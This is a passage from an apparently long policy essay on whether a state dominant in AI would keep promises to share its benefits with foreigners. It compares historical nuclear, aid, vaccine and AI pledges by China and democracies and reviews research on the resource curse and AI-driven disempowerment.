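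### Secrecy, consent and having something to withhold

Secrecy hurt Britain as theories of audience costs would predict, because American voters could not punish Truman for breaking a promise they had never heard of. Attlee could not complain in public without revealing the agreements. China was in the same position until it no longer cared about Soviet goodwill. The open promises have lasted longer, but they are vaguer, and governments have mostly fallen short of them by delaying. Voters could help enforce a promise to share AI only if it were both public and specific.

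The evidence on legislative consent is more mixed than the McMahon case suggests. Congress let the 1958 agreement through and has left it in place for 68 years, as Martin's argument about legislatures implies it would. But Congress also ended the supply of fuel to Tarapur, which the United States had promised in an agreement made openly and under procedures Congress set in 1954. Britain was more useful to the United States in 1958 than India was in 1978, and that may explain the difference better than procedure does.

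In several of these cases, countries received more when they were useful to the supplier or hard to stop. The United States shared weapon designs with Britain after Britain had built its own weapons, and nuclear suppliers opened their markets to India after it had built weapons too. A country that stayed out of nuclear weapons and had no uranium to sell got research reactors and radiotherapy machines. If AI follows this pattern, Kenya would receive useful applications and Britain or Japan something better, while a country that had closed its own AI programme would have given up its best argument for a larger share.

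These cases are too few to settle whether regime type matters. Only one of the two broken bilateral promises came from an autocracy, and the two differed in almost every other way, including the state of the alliance and what the promiser had at stake. The cases are also famous partly because the promises failed. Far fewer historians have studied the hundreds of routine agreements on isotopes and reactor safety that governments kept without dispute.

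The American nuclear monopoly is also an imperfect guide to AI dominance. It lasted four years, American leaders expected it to end, and the United States had few bombs at first and faced a large Soviet army in Europe. A state with AI dominance would be under less pressure to share. But sharing nuclear secrets arms the recipient, whereas much of what an AI leader could share is income or medicine.

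## Pledges and deliveries: China compared with democratic donors

Development aid and foreign loans resemble benefit-sharing more closely than alliances or nuclear secrets do, because the giver has to keep delivering for years. China is now the world's largest official creditor, so researchers can compare an autocracy's deliveries with those of rich democracies.

### Four stages of a pledge

| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
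|---|---|---|
| Announced | A leader names a sum or a project | Nobody signs a contract |
| Signed, or "committed" | Lender and borrower agree on terms | Either side cancels, or the money comes slowly |
| Disbursed | The lender pays out the money | The contractor builds little or nothing |
| Completed | The railway or power station exists | It stands idle, or the borrower cannot afford it |

News reports often compare one country's announcements with another's spending. In October 2016 the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, returned from Beijing with $24 billion in announced loans and investment, but little of it had arrived when he left office in 2022. Commitments can mislead too. Moses, Hwang and colleagues (2023) warn in *A New State of Lending* that their database of Chinese loans to Africa leaves out disbursements, repayments and defaults, so its totals do not show what African governments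 owe.

Even disbursement figures can overstate how much gets built. In 2017 Malaysia borrowed from a Chinese state bank to build two pipelines. The Chinese contractor received almost 90 percent of the contract value for a small fraction of the work, according to *Mind the gap*, a study by Dayant and Stanhope (2024) for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Malaysia cancelled both projects in 2018 and seized at least $330 million from the contractor.

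Many researchers divide what a donor has spent in a period by what it has committed, and call the result an implementation rate. A lender that keeps every promise on schedule will still score below 100 percent. Suppose it signs $10 billion of projects a year for eight years and pays for each in five equal yearly instalments, starting in the year of signing. By the end it has signed $80 billion and paid $60 billion, a rate of 75 percent. A low rate can therefore mean broken promises, slow construction or many recently signed projects.

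China does not publish a full list of its projects, which makes their later stages hard to track. According to the Lowy Institute's *About the Southeast Asia Aid Map*, the institute's researchers fill the gaps with budgets, financial statements, news reports and social media. These sources probably cover signing ceremonies more reliably than quiet cancellations.

### What China has delivered

The largest dataset comes from AidData, a research group at the American university William & Mary. *Chasing China* (Parks, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 30,000 projects that Chinese state lenders and donors financed between 2000 and 2023, worth $2.2 trillion. The United States received more than any other country. One of the researchers told William & Mary (2025) that the share that qualifies as aid had "plummeted", and that Beijing wants to be a creditor nobody can risk antagonising.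 China's foreign ministry replied that its overseas finance follows international practice and market principles.

Both descriptions suggest that most of the $2.2 trillion is a poor measure of generosity. Banks expect loans to be repaid with interest, so paying them out on time is weak evidence of whether China would give income away.

The best evidence on delivery comes from Southeast Asia. Dayant and Stanhope examined 24 Chinese projects there that each cost $1 billion or more, with combined commitments of $77 billion. China had yet to deliver more than $52 billion of this.

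| Status of the project | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 8 | $16 billion |
| On track, two of them much reduced | 8 | $35 billion |
| Unlikely to go ahead | 3 | $5 billion |
| Cancelled | 5 | $21 billion |

China's implementation rate for infrastructure in the region was 35 percent, compared with 64 percent for Japan and 53 percent for the Asian Development Bank. The gap between China and Japan should narrow, because much of China's shortfall is in projects still under way. If China finished all the projects on track at their original size, it would have delivered about two-thirds of the $77 billion. China had also spent more than Japan, $30 billion against $22 billion. A country might reasonably prefer a third of China's very large promise to two-thirds of Japan's smaller one, as long as it gave up nothing in advance in return for the full amount.

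Borrowers caused some of the failures to deliver. Malaysia suspended a railway after a change of government in 2018, then negotiated a lower price. Thailand turned down a Chinese loan and paid for its own line. Myanmar's elected government scaled back a port from $7 billion to $1.3 billion because it feared the debt. The Philippines dropped Chinese funding for two railways, but said China had failed to release the money. Coal plants are in doubt partly because Xi promised in 2021 to stop building them abroad, which China could not do without disappointing some of the countries that had wanted them.

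Some Chinese-backed projects opened on time. The 414-kilometre railway from the Chinese border to Vientiane, the capital of Laos, opened in December 2021 as planned, despite the pandemic. Kenya's line from Mombasa to Nairobi opened in 2017, ahead of schedule, but it was supposed to continue to Uganda and stopped near Naivasha in 2019 after Beijing declined to lend for the next stretch. Indonesia's high-speed line from Jakarta to Bandung opened in 2023, four years late and $1.2 billion over budget. A railway that stops halfway to the border is worth much less than half of a finished one, and the same would be true of a half-built data centre.

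### Summit pledges to Africa

China and African governments hold a summit every three years, at which China announces its total pledge. It pledged $60 billion in 2015 and again in 2018, $40 billion in 2021, and 360 billion yuan (about $50 billion) in 2024.

China's actual lending to Africa has fallen since it peaked at almost $30 billion in 2016. It was $2.1 billion in 2024, according to Semafor's *China pulls back on funding African projects*, which cites Boston University's database, and has averaged just over $2 billion a year since 2020. African governments now repay China more than they receive in new loans, according to Semafor's *China moves from Africa lender to debt collector* (2026).

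China's 2021 pledge had four parts of $10 billion each: credit for African banks, finance for African exports, investment by Chinese companies, and a transfer of reserve assets that the International Monetary Fund had issued to China. Only some of this would appear in a database of loans to governments, so the gap between the pledge and recorded loans does not mean that China delivered only a twentieth of what it pledged. A Chinese company's purchase of a mine could count towards the total even if the company would have bought the mine anyway. The overall pledge is therefore hard to break and nearly useless to a recipient, who cannot tell what share of it is owed to whom.

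The estimated loan totals also change. The Boston University Global Development Policy Center's *Relative Risk and the Rate of Return* put lending from 2000 to 2023 at $182.28 billion. The center's *Global China Initiative* gives a lower total, $180.87 billion, for 2000 to 2024, even though it covers an extra year. The researchers must have cut about $3.5 billion from their figures for earlier years, which is more than China lent in 2024.

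### Networks, data centres and hidden terms

China's technology projects abroad, which it calls the Digital Silk Road, are the closest example in this record to sharing AI. Senegal opened a government data centre in 2021, built with Huawei equipment and a Chinese loan, and its president ordered officials to move state data there from foreign servers. A Chinese-built communications satellite for Nigeria failed in 2008, a year after launch, and the manufacturer replaced it in 2011 at no further charge.

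Papua New Guinea had a worse experience. A national data centre that Huawei built there, also with a Chinese loan, opened in 2018. An Australian-funded review found outdated encryption and too little money for upkeep, which left the centre barely used. Huawei said the project met industry standards. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had built as a gift, had sent data to Shanghai every night for years. China and the African Union denied it. A recipient of AI systems would need to ask who will maintain them and who else can access them, as well as whether they will be delivered.

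Citizens of borrowing countries often could not see the terms of Chinese loans. In 2021 a team that included AidData researchers read 100 Chinese loan contracts with 24 countries. Every contract in the sample from 2014 onwards had a confidentiality clause. The China Development Bank's contracts also treated a break in diplomatic relations with China as a default, which would let the bank demand immediate repayment. Kenya's government published parts of its railway loan only in 2022, eight years after signing it, so until then Kenyans could not tell whether the lender had fallen short. Banks from democracies have made secret loans too. Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, helped arrange about $2 billion in loans to Mozambican state companies in 2013 and 2014, and Mozambique's parliament and the International Monetary Fund did not know about most of them.

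### What democracies promised and delivered

In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer ones deal with climate change. By the OECD's count they reached $83 billion in 2020 and $116 billion in 2022, so they met the target two years late. Most of the public money took the form of loans, which the OECD counts at full value. Oxfam, a charity, counts only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift, and estimates that the real help in 2022 was at most about a third of the official figure.

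Nobody had divided the $100 billion among the donors, so no single government was in breach when the total fell short. How much the United States paid depended heavily on who was president. Barack Obama pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, the main UN fund for climate finance, and paid $1 billion, half of it three days before leaving office. Donald Trump paid nothing in his first term. Joe Biden paid another $1 billion and pledged $3 billion more, but in 2025 Trump cancelled the outstanding $4 billion, two-thirds of what Obama and Biden had pledged.

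China counts as a developing country under these rules, so it owes nothing. In 2015 it volunteered 20 billion yuan for its own climate fund, about the same as Obama's pledge. Years later, by most outside accounts, it had spent only a small part of that.

In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income in aid. Four met that target in 2024: Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Luxembourg. In 2005 the leaders of the G8, a group of large economies, promised Africa an extra $25 billion a year by 2010, but Africa received less than half of that increase.

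Britain's experience shows that a statute can give foreign recipients little protection. Britain reached the target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on aid in 2013, and Parliament made the target a legal duty in 2015. In 2021 the government cut aid to 0.5 percent without repealing the law, because a minister who misses the target only has to explain why to Parliament. In 2025 it announced a further cut to 0.3 percent by 2027 to pay for defence. This qualifies Martin's argument that legislatures make promises firmer, since nobody had the power to enforce Britain's target.

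The United States cut aid further and faster. Dayant, Stanhope and colleagues (2025) report in *Southeast Asia Aid Map* that the Trump administration halted about $60 billion of aid, most of the American programme, in early 2025. They also judge that the two main Western answers to China's building programme in Southeast Asia, the EU's Global Gateway and a set of clean-energy partnerships, have had little effect so far. In 2023 China spent billions of dollars on infrastructure in the region, while the United States spent $59 million and Britain $6 million.

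Democracies have kept some expensive promises. In 2003 George W. Bush pledged $15 billion over five years to fight AIDS abroad, and Congress provided more than that. The programme, PEPFAR, continued through three changes of president until the 2025 freeze on US foreign aid disrupted it. Japan has also delivered steadily in Southeast Asia for decades. Democracies' records differ from one another at least as much as China's differs from the average democracy's.

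### Vaccines, when everyone wanted the same thing

Covid vaccines are a closer match for scarce AI chips than roads are, because in 2021 those promising doses also wanted them for themselves. COVAX, the international scheme to supply poorer countries, hoped to ship 2 billion doses that year and shipped fewer than 1 billion. Its main early supplier was a company in India, which stopped exporting vaccines in the spring of 2021 during a severe wave of infections. India resumed deliveries to COVAX in November.

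The G7 countries promised in June 2021 to share a billion COVID-19 vaccine doses within a year. By their own count, they had provided about 1.2 billion by the following June. They kept the promise after securing enough for their own citizens, and many doses came late. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly because the doses were about to expire.

Xi said in August 2021 that China would try to provide 2 billion Covid-19 vaccine doses to the world by the end of the year, and Chinese officials said in December that it had. Outside trackers counted fewer. China sold most of its doses, while the G7 mainly donated its own. In November Xi promised Africa another billion doses, including 600 million as donations. Far fewer arrived, partly because demand had collapsed. China did start exporting earlier than the G7, when it had very few infections at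 home and could spare the supply.

So a democracy and an autocracy both shared most readily when they had least use for the goods. An AI leader whose own companies were short of computing power would be in India's position, but without an epidemic to justify keeping supplies at home. A surplus would make sharing more likely, as it did with vaccines, but AI companies have so far found a use for all the chips they can buy.

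### China's offers on AI

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement that set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. It had 37 members soon afterwards, including Kenya, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Russia, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. A council of members will make decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. WAICO's tasks include training, matching suppliers with countries that want AI, and supporting the UN. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, according to a foreign ministry briefing cited in Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

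In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, given the day after the signing, Xi (2026) promised developing countries that over five years China would offer 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars, build AI application centres with six regional groups such as the African Union, and let 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system.

These promises are far easier to check than anything in the Pax Silica Declaration, because anyone will be able to count the trainees in 2031. But the promises are small. Spread over 130 developing countries, 5,000 places come to about 38 per country, or fewer than eight a year. Xi offered no computing power, money or share of income, and nothing that would alter the balance of power. Keeping these promises would show little more than that a government can run a training scheme.

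China's more valuable contribution comes from its companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others publish the weights of many of their models (the numbers that make up a trained system), so anyone can download and run them. Like the Lanzhou equipment, a downloaded copy can't be taken back, so relying on one takes less trust than relying on future access. Users still have to trust that the model contains no hidden behaviour, and they need the hardware to run it. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at one byte each. Holding it in memory would take 15 Nvidia H200 chips, whose export the United States controls.

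China may restrict overseas access to its future models. On 8 July 2026, nine days before Xi praised open source in a speech, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that models with 2 trillion parameters or more could need permission. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size.

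The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source releases. It also leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Beijing would thus supervise sharing it cannot undo, such as open-source releases, but not hosted access, which it can cut off at any time. That suits a government that wants to keep its leverage. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse such as AI-written malicious code, and that the rules target no country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Preventing misuse is compatible with keeping leverage, and Washington gives similar reasons for its own controls.

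So far the government has not stopped the releases. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, days after the proposal, a social media account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants people to know it could stop such releases.

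Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says Chinese companies might stop releasing open models of their own accord because larger models cost more to train, which makes charging for them tempting, and stronger models are more dangerous to release. Writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she sees Xi's continued support for open source as a chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology while cheap and open American alternatives are scarce. If she is right, Chinese companies give their models away to win users because they trail the leaders, and they would have less reason to do so once they were ahead.

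### Hong Kong and the South China Sea

In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, a treaty registered with the UN, China stated that Hong Kong would keep its social and economic system, its freedoms and a high degree of autonomy for 50 years after 1997. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on the city, and in 2021 it cut the directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90. Britain says China is in breach. Beijing says the law restored order after the violent protests of 2019, the city keeps its own system, and the policies in the treaty were China's own and not a promise to Britain. In 2017 China's foreign ministry had called the treaty a historical document without practical significance.

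Hong Kong fits the power-shift problem well. When China promised the city autonomy in 1984, its economy was smaller than Britain's, but by 2020 it was about five times larger. Hong Kong's output fell from about 18 percent of mainland China's in 1997 to under 3 percent in 2020, so Beijing also had less to lose by alarming the city's investors. Yet Beijing kept much of the promise for about two decades, and Hong Kong still has its own currency and commercial law.

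In September 2015 Xi stood beside Obama at the White House and said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where it was building artificial islands. By 2018 China had put missiles on three of them. Beijing says the islands are Chinese territory and the weapons are for defence, and it blames American naval patrols for militarising the area. Xi also stated an intention rather than making a promise, which left China more room to change course.

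### How much a delivery proves

The Lowy Institute finds that Chinese aid in the Pacific rises and falls with diplomacy, for instance when a country switches its recognition from Taiwan to Beijing. Western donors also reward friendly governments. This makes a good delivery record hard to interpret, because a state that means to keep its word and a state that is only buying support will both deliver.

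Suppose a recipient thinks a promiser is equally likely to be sincere or an opportunist. When delivery serves the promiser's interest, a sincere state delivers 90 percent of the time and an opportunist 80 percent. After one delivery, the recipient's estimate of the chance that the promiser is sincere should rise from 50 percent to only 53 percent. After five in a row, it should be 64 percent, or less if the same interest explains all five. Suppose instead that delivery requires a sacrifice, and that a sincere state delivers 70 percent of the time and an opportunist only 20 percent. A single delivery then raises the estimate to 78 percent, more than five deliveries that served the promiser's interest.

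China has kept a costly promise at least once. Between 1970 and 1975, when it was one of the poorest countries in the world, it built a railway of about 1,860 kilometres from Zambia to the Tanzanian coast and financed it with an interest-free loan. China wanted African votes to take Taiwan's seat at the UN, but it finished the railway after winning the seat in 1971. Among democracies, Norway and Sweden have met the UN aid target of 0.7 percent of national income for about half a century.

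These donors all had rivals, but a state with AI dominance would not. The end of the Cold War suggests what can happen when a rival disappears. Aid from the rich democracies fell from 0.33 percent of their national income in 1992 to 0.22 percent in 1997, even as they grew richer. Budget deficits explain part of the fall, and aid recovered in the following decade. The United States, the democracy most likely to lead in AI, made some of the deepest cuts. It never accepted the 0.7 percent target, and it gave a little over 0.2 percent even before the cuts of 2025.

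## Comparative history: governments that need citizens and allies less

Donors gave less aid after the Cold War partly because they needed poor countries less. A government might treat its own citizens the same way if it stopped needing their work, taxes and military service. The case for trusting a democracy's promises to foreigners assumes that its citizens will punish a leader who breaks them. If AI weakened citizens' power over the government, those promises could become less credible even if elections continued.

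### The intelligence curse

The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) sets out this worry in detail. Drago and Laine think that governments look after ordinary people because those people produce taxable income and can vote governments out or overthrow them. Their argument has four steps, and the quality of the evidence differs from step to step.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
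|---|---|
| Governments concede votes, schools and legal rights to people whose work, taxes and military service they need | Mostly observed, though rulers also had other reasons |
| AI, and later robots, do this work better and more cheaply | Forecast, though AI already does some office work |
| Governments live on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages | Forecast |
| Governments that no longer need people stop investing in them and listening to them | Inferred from oil states, most of which were never democracies |

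Suppose a government collects 100 in taxes, 80 of it from workers, and the workers demand reforms that would cost 30. If they could withhold half their taxes, refusing would cost the government 40, so it would give way. Now suppose AI companies pay 300 and workers only 20. Withholding half would then cost the government only 10, so it could refuse. It could also afford the reforms far more easily, so the outcome would depend more on what its leaders wanted.

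Drago and Laine compare a government that needs its citizens less because of AI to a rentier state, which gets its revenue from a resource instead of from taxes on its people's work. Many rentier states have poor schools and unaccountable rulers, a pattern economists call the resource curse. They expect the AI version to be worse, because oil production still needs some workers and the oil eventually runs out.

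*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments depend on people for more than taxes. Institutions serve people partly because of deliberate controls such as voting, and partly because they cannot run without people. Even a totalitarian state needs human police and soldiers, who may refuse an order. If AI systems did these jobs, voting alone would have to keep the state in line. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians and carried out decisions too complicated for anyone to check. Governments would find it hard to resist automating because they would fear falling behind rivals that automated faster.

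Foreign recipients also rely on those officials. A civil servant might object to stopping payments that a treaty requires, and a general might refuse to seize a data centre in an allied country. Replacing them with an AI system that simply followed orders would remove this protection, which no treaty mentions.

Drago and Laine discuss foreigners only briefly, but expect foreigners to do badly. They think governments, even that of the United States, would find it hard to extend a basic income to non-citizens. They also expect less immigration, since countries admit foreigners largely for their work.

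The United States still depends heavily on its workers. In 2024 individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of federal revenue, and corporate income tax about 11 percent. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would treat a shift towards figures like these as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

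Workers also still receive much of US output. Kulveit and colleagues put their share at around 60 percent and say it has stayed close to that for more than a century. On a narrower measure, which counts only employees' pay and benefits, the share is roughly half. A government whose workers receive that much is still far from being able to ignore them.

Nobody has yet observed a state that could do without most of its people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The historical parts of the argument are easier to test.

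### Does oil weaken democracy?

Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to test whether a state's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ross controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the state's earlier score. He estimated that a state as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points.

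In Ross's model, oil harms democracy more in poor countries than in rich ones. When a country of 20 million people finds a field that produces $10 billion of oil a year for export, its democracy score falls by 0.93 points if income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Ross found no discernible harm in Norway, Britain or the United States. This is reassuring because AI wealth would first reach countries at least as rich as these, but that wealth could be much larger relative to the economy than an oil field.

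Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, so comparisons between countries can mislead. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself over time. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, investigated this weakness with data going back to 1800. They judged that as resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of 53 countries that relied on resources. It tended to rise in 19 and showed no clear pattern in 26. They also found no resource curse in statistical models of up to 163 countries.

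Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated its contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Andersen and Ross found no strong evidence that oil hindered democracy before this change, but clear evidence afterwards. Since 1980, countries without much oil have become democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

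Andersen and Ross also objected that Haber and Menaldo had compared oil states only with their own pasts. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries moved much further toward democracy. Lall (2017) used statistical estimates to fill gaps in the data and found support for Andersen and Ross.

The estimated effect is modest, and its size depends on which year is treated as the turning point. With 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years. With 1984, it lowers the score by 4.7 points.

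If Andersen and Ross are right, a resource weakens accountability mainly when the government controls the money. Private companies own the leading American AI models. If they kept most of the profits, the federal government would still need other taxpayers, although the companies would gain political power of their own. If the government nationalised the companies or came to depend on their taxes, it would look more like an oil-funded government of the 1980s.

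A resource curse could work by bringing democracies down or by keeping autocracies in place. Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, tested these possibilities separately with data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They estimated how a country's chance of being a democracy depended on its resource income and on whether it had been a democracy the year before. In an autocracy like Saudi Arabia, a 10 percent rise in resource dependence lowered the chance of democracy the following year by about 12 percent, for example from 5 percent to 4.4. In democracies the effect was close to zero. The model's coefficient for resource income is −5.13 in autocracies, and the 4.88 added for democracies nearly cancels it.

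This is good news for anyone relying on a democracy, but the evidence has a major limitation. Every country that Wiens and colleagues class as highly dependent on resources was an autocracy, so their estimate for a democracy that lives mainly on resources extrapolates from democracies that don't. Venezuela came closer than most democracies to living mainly on resources. It had held competitive elections since 1958, but Hugo Chávez, first elected in 1998, weakened the courts and the press during an oil boom.

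Other evidence suggests that earlier institutions matter. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found signs of an oil curse when they left out countries' existing institutions. Guyana, a fragile democracy, began producing oil in 2019, and Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that its politics have not fundamentally changed. The effect may be reversible, according to *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, which compares oil-rich countries before and after their production peaked.

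Autocrats also differ in how well they provide for their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. By 2010 Oman had cut child deaths from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while Equatorial Guinea had cut them only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine quote this comparison from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain such differences by how much rulers fear revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that rulers would still fear revolt if they had AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. Foreigners could never rely on that fear, since they can't revolt against another country's ruler.

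The oil studies give a foreign government more reason to trust an American promise than a Chinese one. AI wealth would probably help China's leaders to remain unaccountable, and it might have little effect on American elections. But those elections make the government answer to Americans, so the more relevant question for foreigners is how resource wealth changes a country's behaviour abroad.

### Oil states and commitments to foreigners

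Ross and Voeten (2015), in *Oil and International Cooperation*, compared up to 177 countries with themselves over time between 1970 and 2006, and sorted international organisations by how much freedom a member gives up. A country whose exports went from no oil to all oil would belong to about one fewer of the demanding organisations, compared with an average of 31. Its acceptance of international courts, scored from 0 to 100 with an average of 27, would fall by about 7 points. Oil made no measurable difference to membership of organisations that demand almost nothing.

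Ross and Voeten's explanation is that many governments accept binding rules to reassure foreign investors and open foreign markets, but an oil exporter attracts investors and customers anyway. Venezuela's government seized 1,087 companies between 2004 and 2011 and vowed to ignore an arbitration ruling in favour of ExxonMobil, yet it still received major new oil investment. In Mexico, by contrast, oil fell from 80 to 10 percent of exports between 1985 and 1999, and the country joined the main world trade bodies and signed a free-trade agreement with the United States and Canada. Ross and Voeten regard their evidence for this explanation as only suggestive.

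They also found that becoming a major oil exporter lowered a country's acceptance of courts by 3.8 points, while becoming a democracy raised it by 1.6. If the two effects add up, a country that went through both changes would end about 2 points lower than it started. So a resource that the whole world wants can more than offset democracy's effect on a country's willingness to bind itself.

The study measures which commitments governments accept, and a government that signs fewer may still keep the ones it signs. The effects are also small. But every exporter in the data had competitors, and a state with AI dominance would have none, so investors and customers would have even less power to demand binding terms. The study therefore gives other states a reason to seek commitments before the leader's AI becomes indispensable.

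### Norway, a democracy before it was an oil state

Norway is a hard case for the view that resource wealth corrupts government. When prospectors found a major oil field there in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials and a critical press. It saves its oil income in a public fund, which was worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. Even Drago and Laine's best case for the future is a much richer but more unequal and static Norway.

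Norway has not faced the conditions that AI could create. Oil supplies only about 30 percent of the state's revenue, and the government still conscripts some of its young people. Nobody knows how Norwegian democracy would fare if citizens supplied only a tenth of the revenue and none of the soldiers.

Norwegians have been wary of binding commitments. They voted against joining the European Community in 1972, a year after oil production began, and against joining the European Union in 1994, when exports were at record levels. Ross and Voeten cite research suggesting that voters could refuse because Europe would buy their oil anyway. Norway did accept most of the EU's market rules through a separate agreement.

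Norway has been generous, giving about 1 percent of its national income in foreign aid. But even this well-run democracy keeps about 99 percent of its income, and its parliament can change the terms of that aid. A country that trusted an AI leader to behave like Norway could reasonably expect steady help, but not a large share or a say in decisions.

### Mass armies, taxes and the vote

Governments have also needed people as soldiers. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied taxes in 20 countries over two centuries and found that extending the vote did little by itself to raise taxes on the rich. These taxes rose most in countries that fought the world wars with mass armies. Ordinary men were risking their lives, so politicians could argue that the rich should contribute their wealth. The top rate of US income tax rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in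 1918.

Mass armies also helped to widen the vote, though less consistently. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21, including many soldiers who had lacked it, and to many women over 30. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18, largely because it was drafting men who were too young to vote. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a war, and the Soviet Union raised an enormous army without giving its people a real choice in elections.

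Drago and Laine trace the pattern to ancient times. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could arm themselves with it dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies, and power spread more widely. AI could have either effect. Cheap drones might arm many people, while weapons that depend on giant data centres would favour whoever controls those centres.

The decades since the draft ended show which concessions last. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, when the top income tax rate was 70 percent. By 1988 the rate was 28 percent, and it is now 37. The voting age is still 18. Congress can change a tax rate by passing a law, but raising the voting age would take a constitutional amendment. The end of the draft was only one of many reasons for the tax cuts, but the contrast is relevant to AI because a promise to share AI income with foreigners would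 be a budget decision, much more like a tax rate than a voting right.

### Why citizens might keep their influence

Laws and elections don't lapse just because the original reasons for them have gone. Most retired Americans neither work nor serve in the armed forces, yet Social Security took more than a fifth of federal spending in 2024, and few politicians dare to propose cutting it because pensioners vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the country still needs its workers, so nobody has seen votes protect people in a country that doesn't. Either way, foreign recipients of AI income would have no American votes and would not be part of the American workforce.

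Citizens could also own part of the AI economy, but Alaska's experience shows that the form of ownership matters. The state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money during a budget crisis. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend depended on annual appropriations, despite the formula in state law. The cut made Walker unpopular, and he abandoned his re-election campaign in 2018. His successor had promised full dividends, but the state has usually paid less than the formula would give.

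Alaskans thus lost part of an income they thought was theirs, even though they could vote and cared a great deal about it. Foreigners' similar claims on American AI income would be easier to cut. Company shares would be harder to take away than a dividend that legislators must approve each year, but the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that Americans hold. Unless ownership spreads, most voters would have little reason to defend shareholders, foreign or American.

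People might also keep their influence by using AI themselves. Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make individuals more productive, and eventually AI systems that answer to each user. A person with such tools could still earn a taxable income and perhaps challenge the powerful. This depends on people still adding something that AI systems working alone do not.

The change may also be slow. Drago and Laine expect regulation, unions, cautious managers and the difficulty of building robots to delay automation. While the government still needed its citizens, they would then have time to write protections into law. But slow change is harder to notice. Andersen and Ross found that the effect of oil was almost five times as large when they measured it over five years instead of one. Kulveit and colleagues think people could grow richer throughout the transition and see no reason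 to object until they had lost the means to do so.

Drago and Laine also expect several countries to have powerful AI and none to dominate. No state would then have AI dominance to share, and a country that Washington had let down could turn to another supplier.

### What a leading AI state still needs from others

Allies cannot vote in American elections, but they control things the United States needs. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whom Ross and Voeten quote, distinguish trade that a country could easily do without from trade that it could not. In their example, a country that imports all its oil depends on its suppliers far more than one that imports furs and perfume of equal value. Advanced chips are now more like oil for the United States, which could not easily do without them.

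| What the United States needs | Main foreign sources | How far AI could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print chips | ASML in the Netherlands, with mirrors from Zeiss in Germany | AI could help with the design, but building the machines and their supply chain would probably take many years |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, so this could take several years |
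| Memory chips | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea | The American company Micron could expand within a few years |
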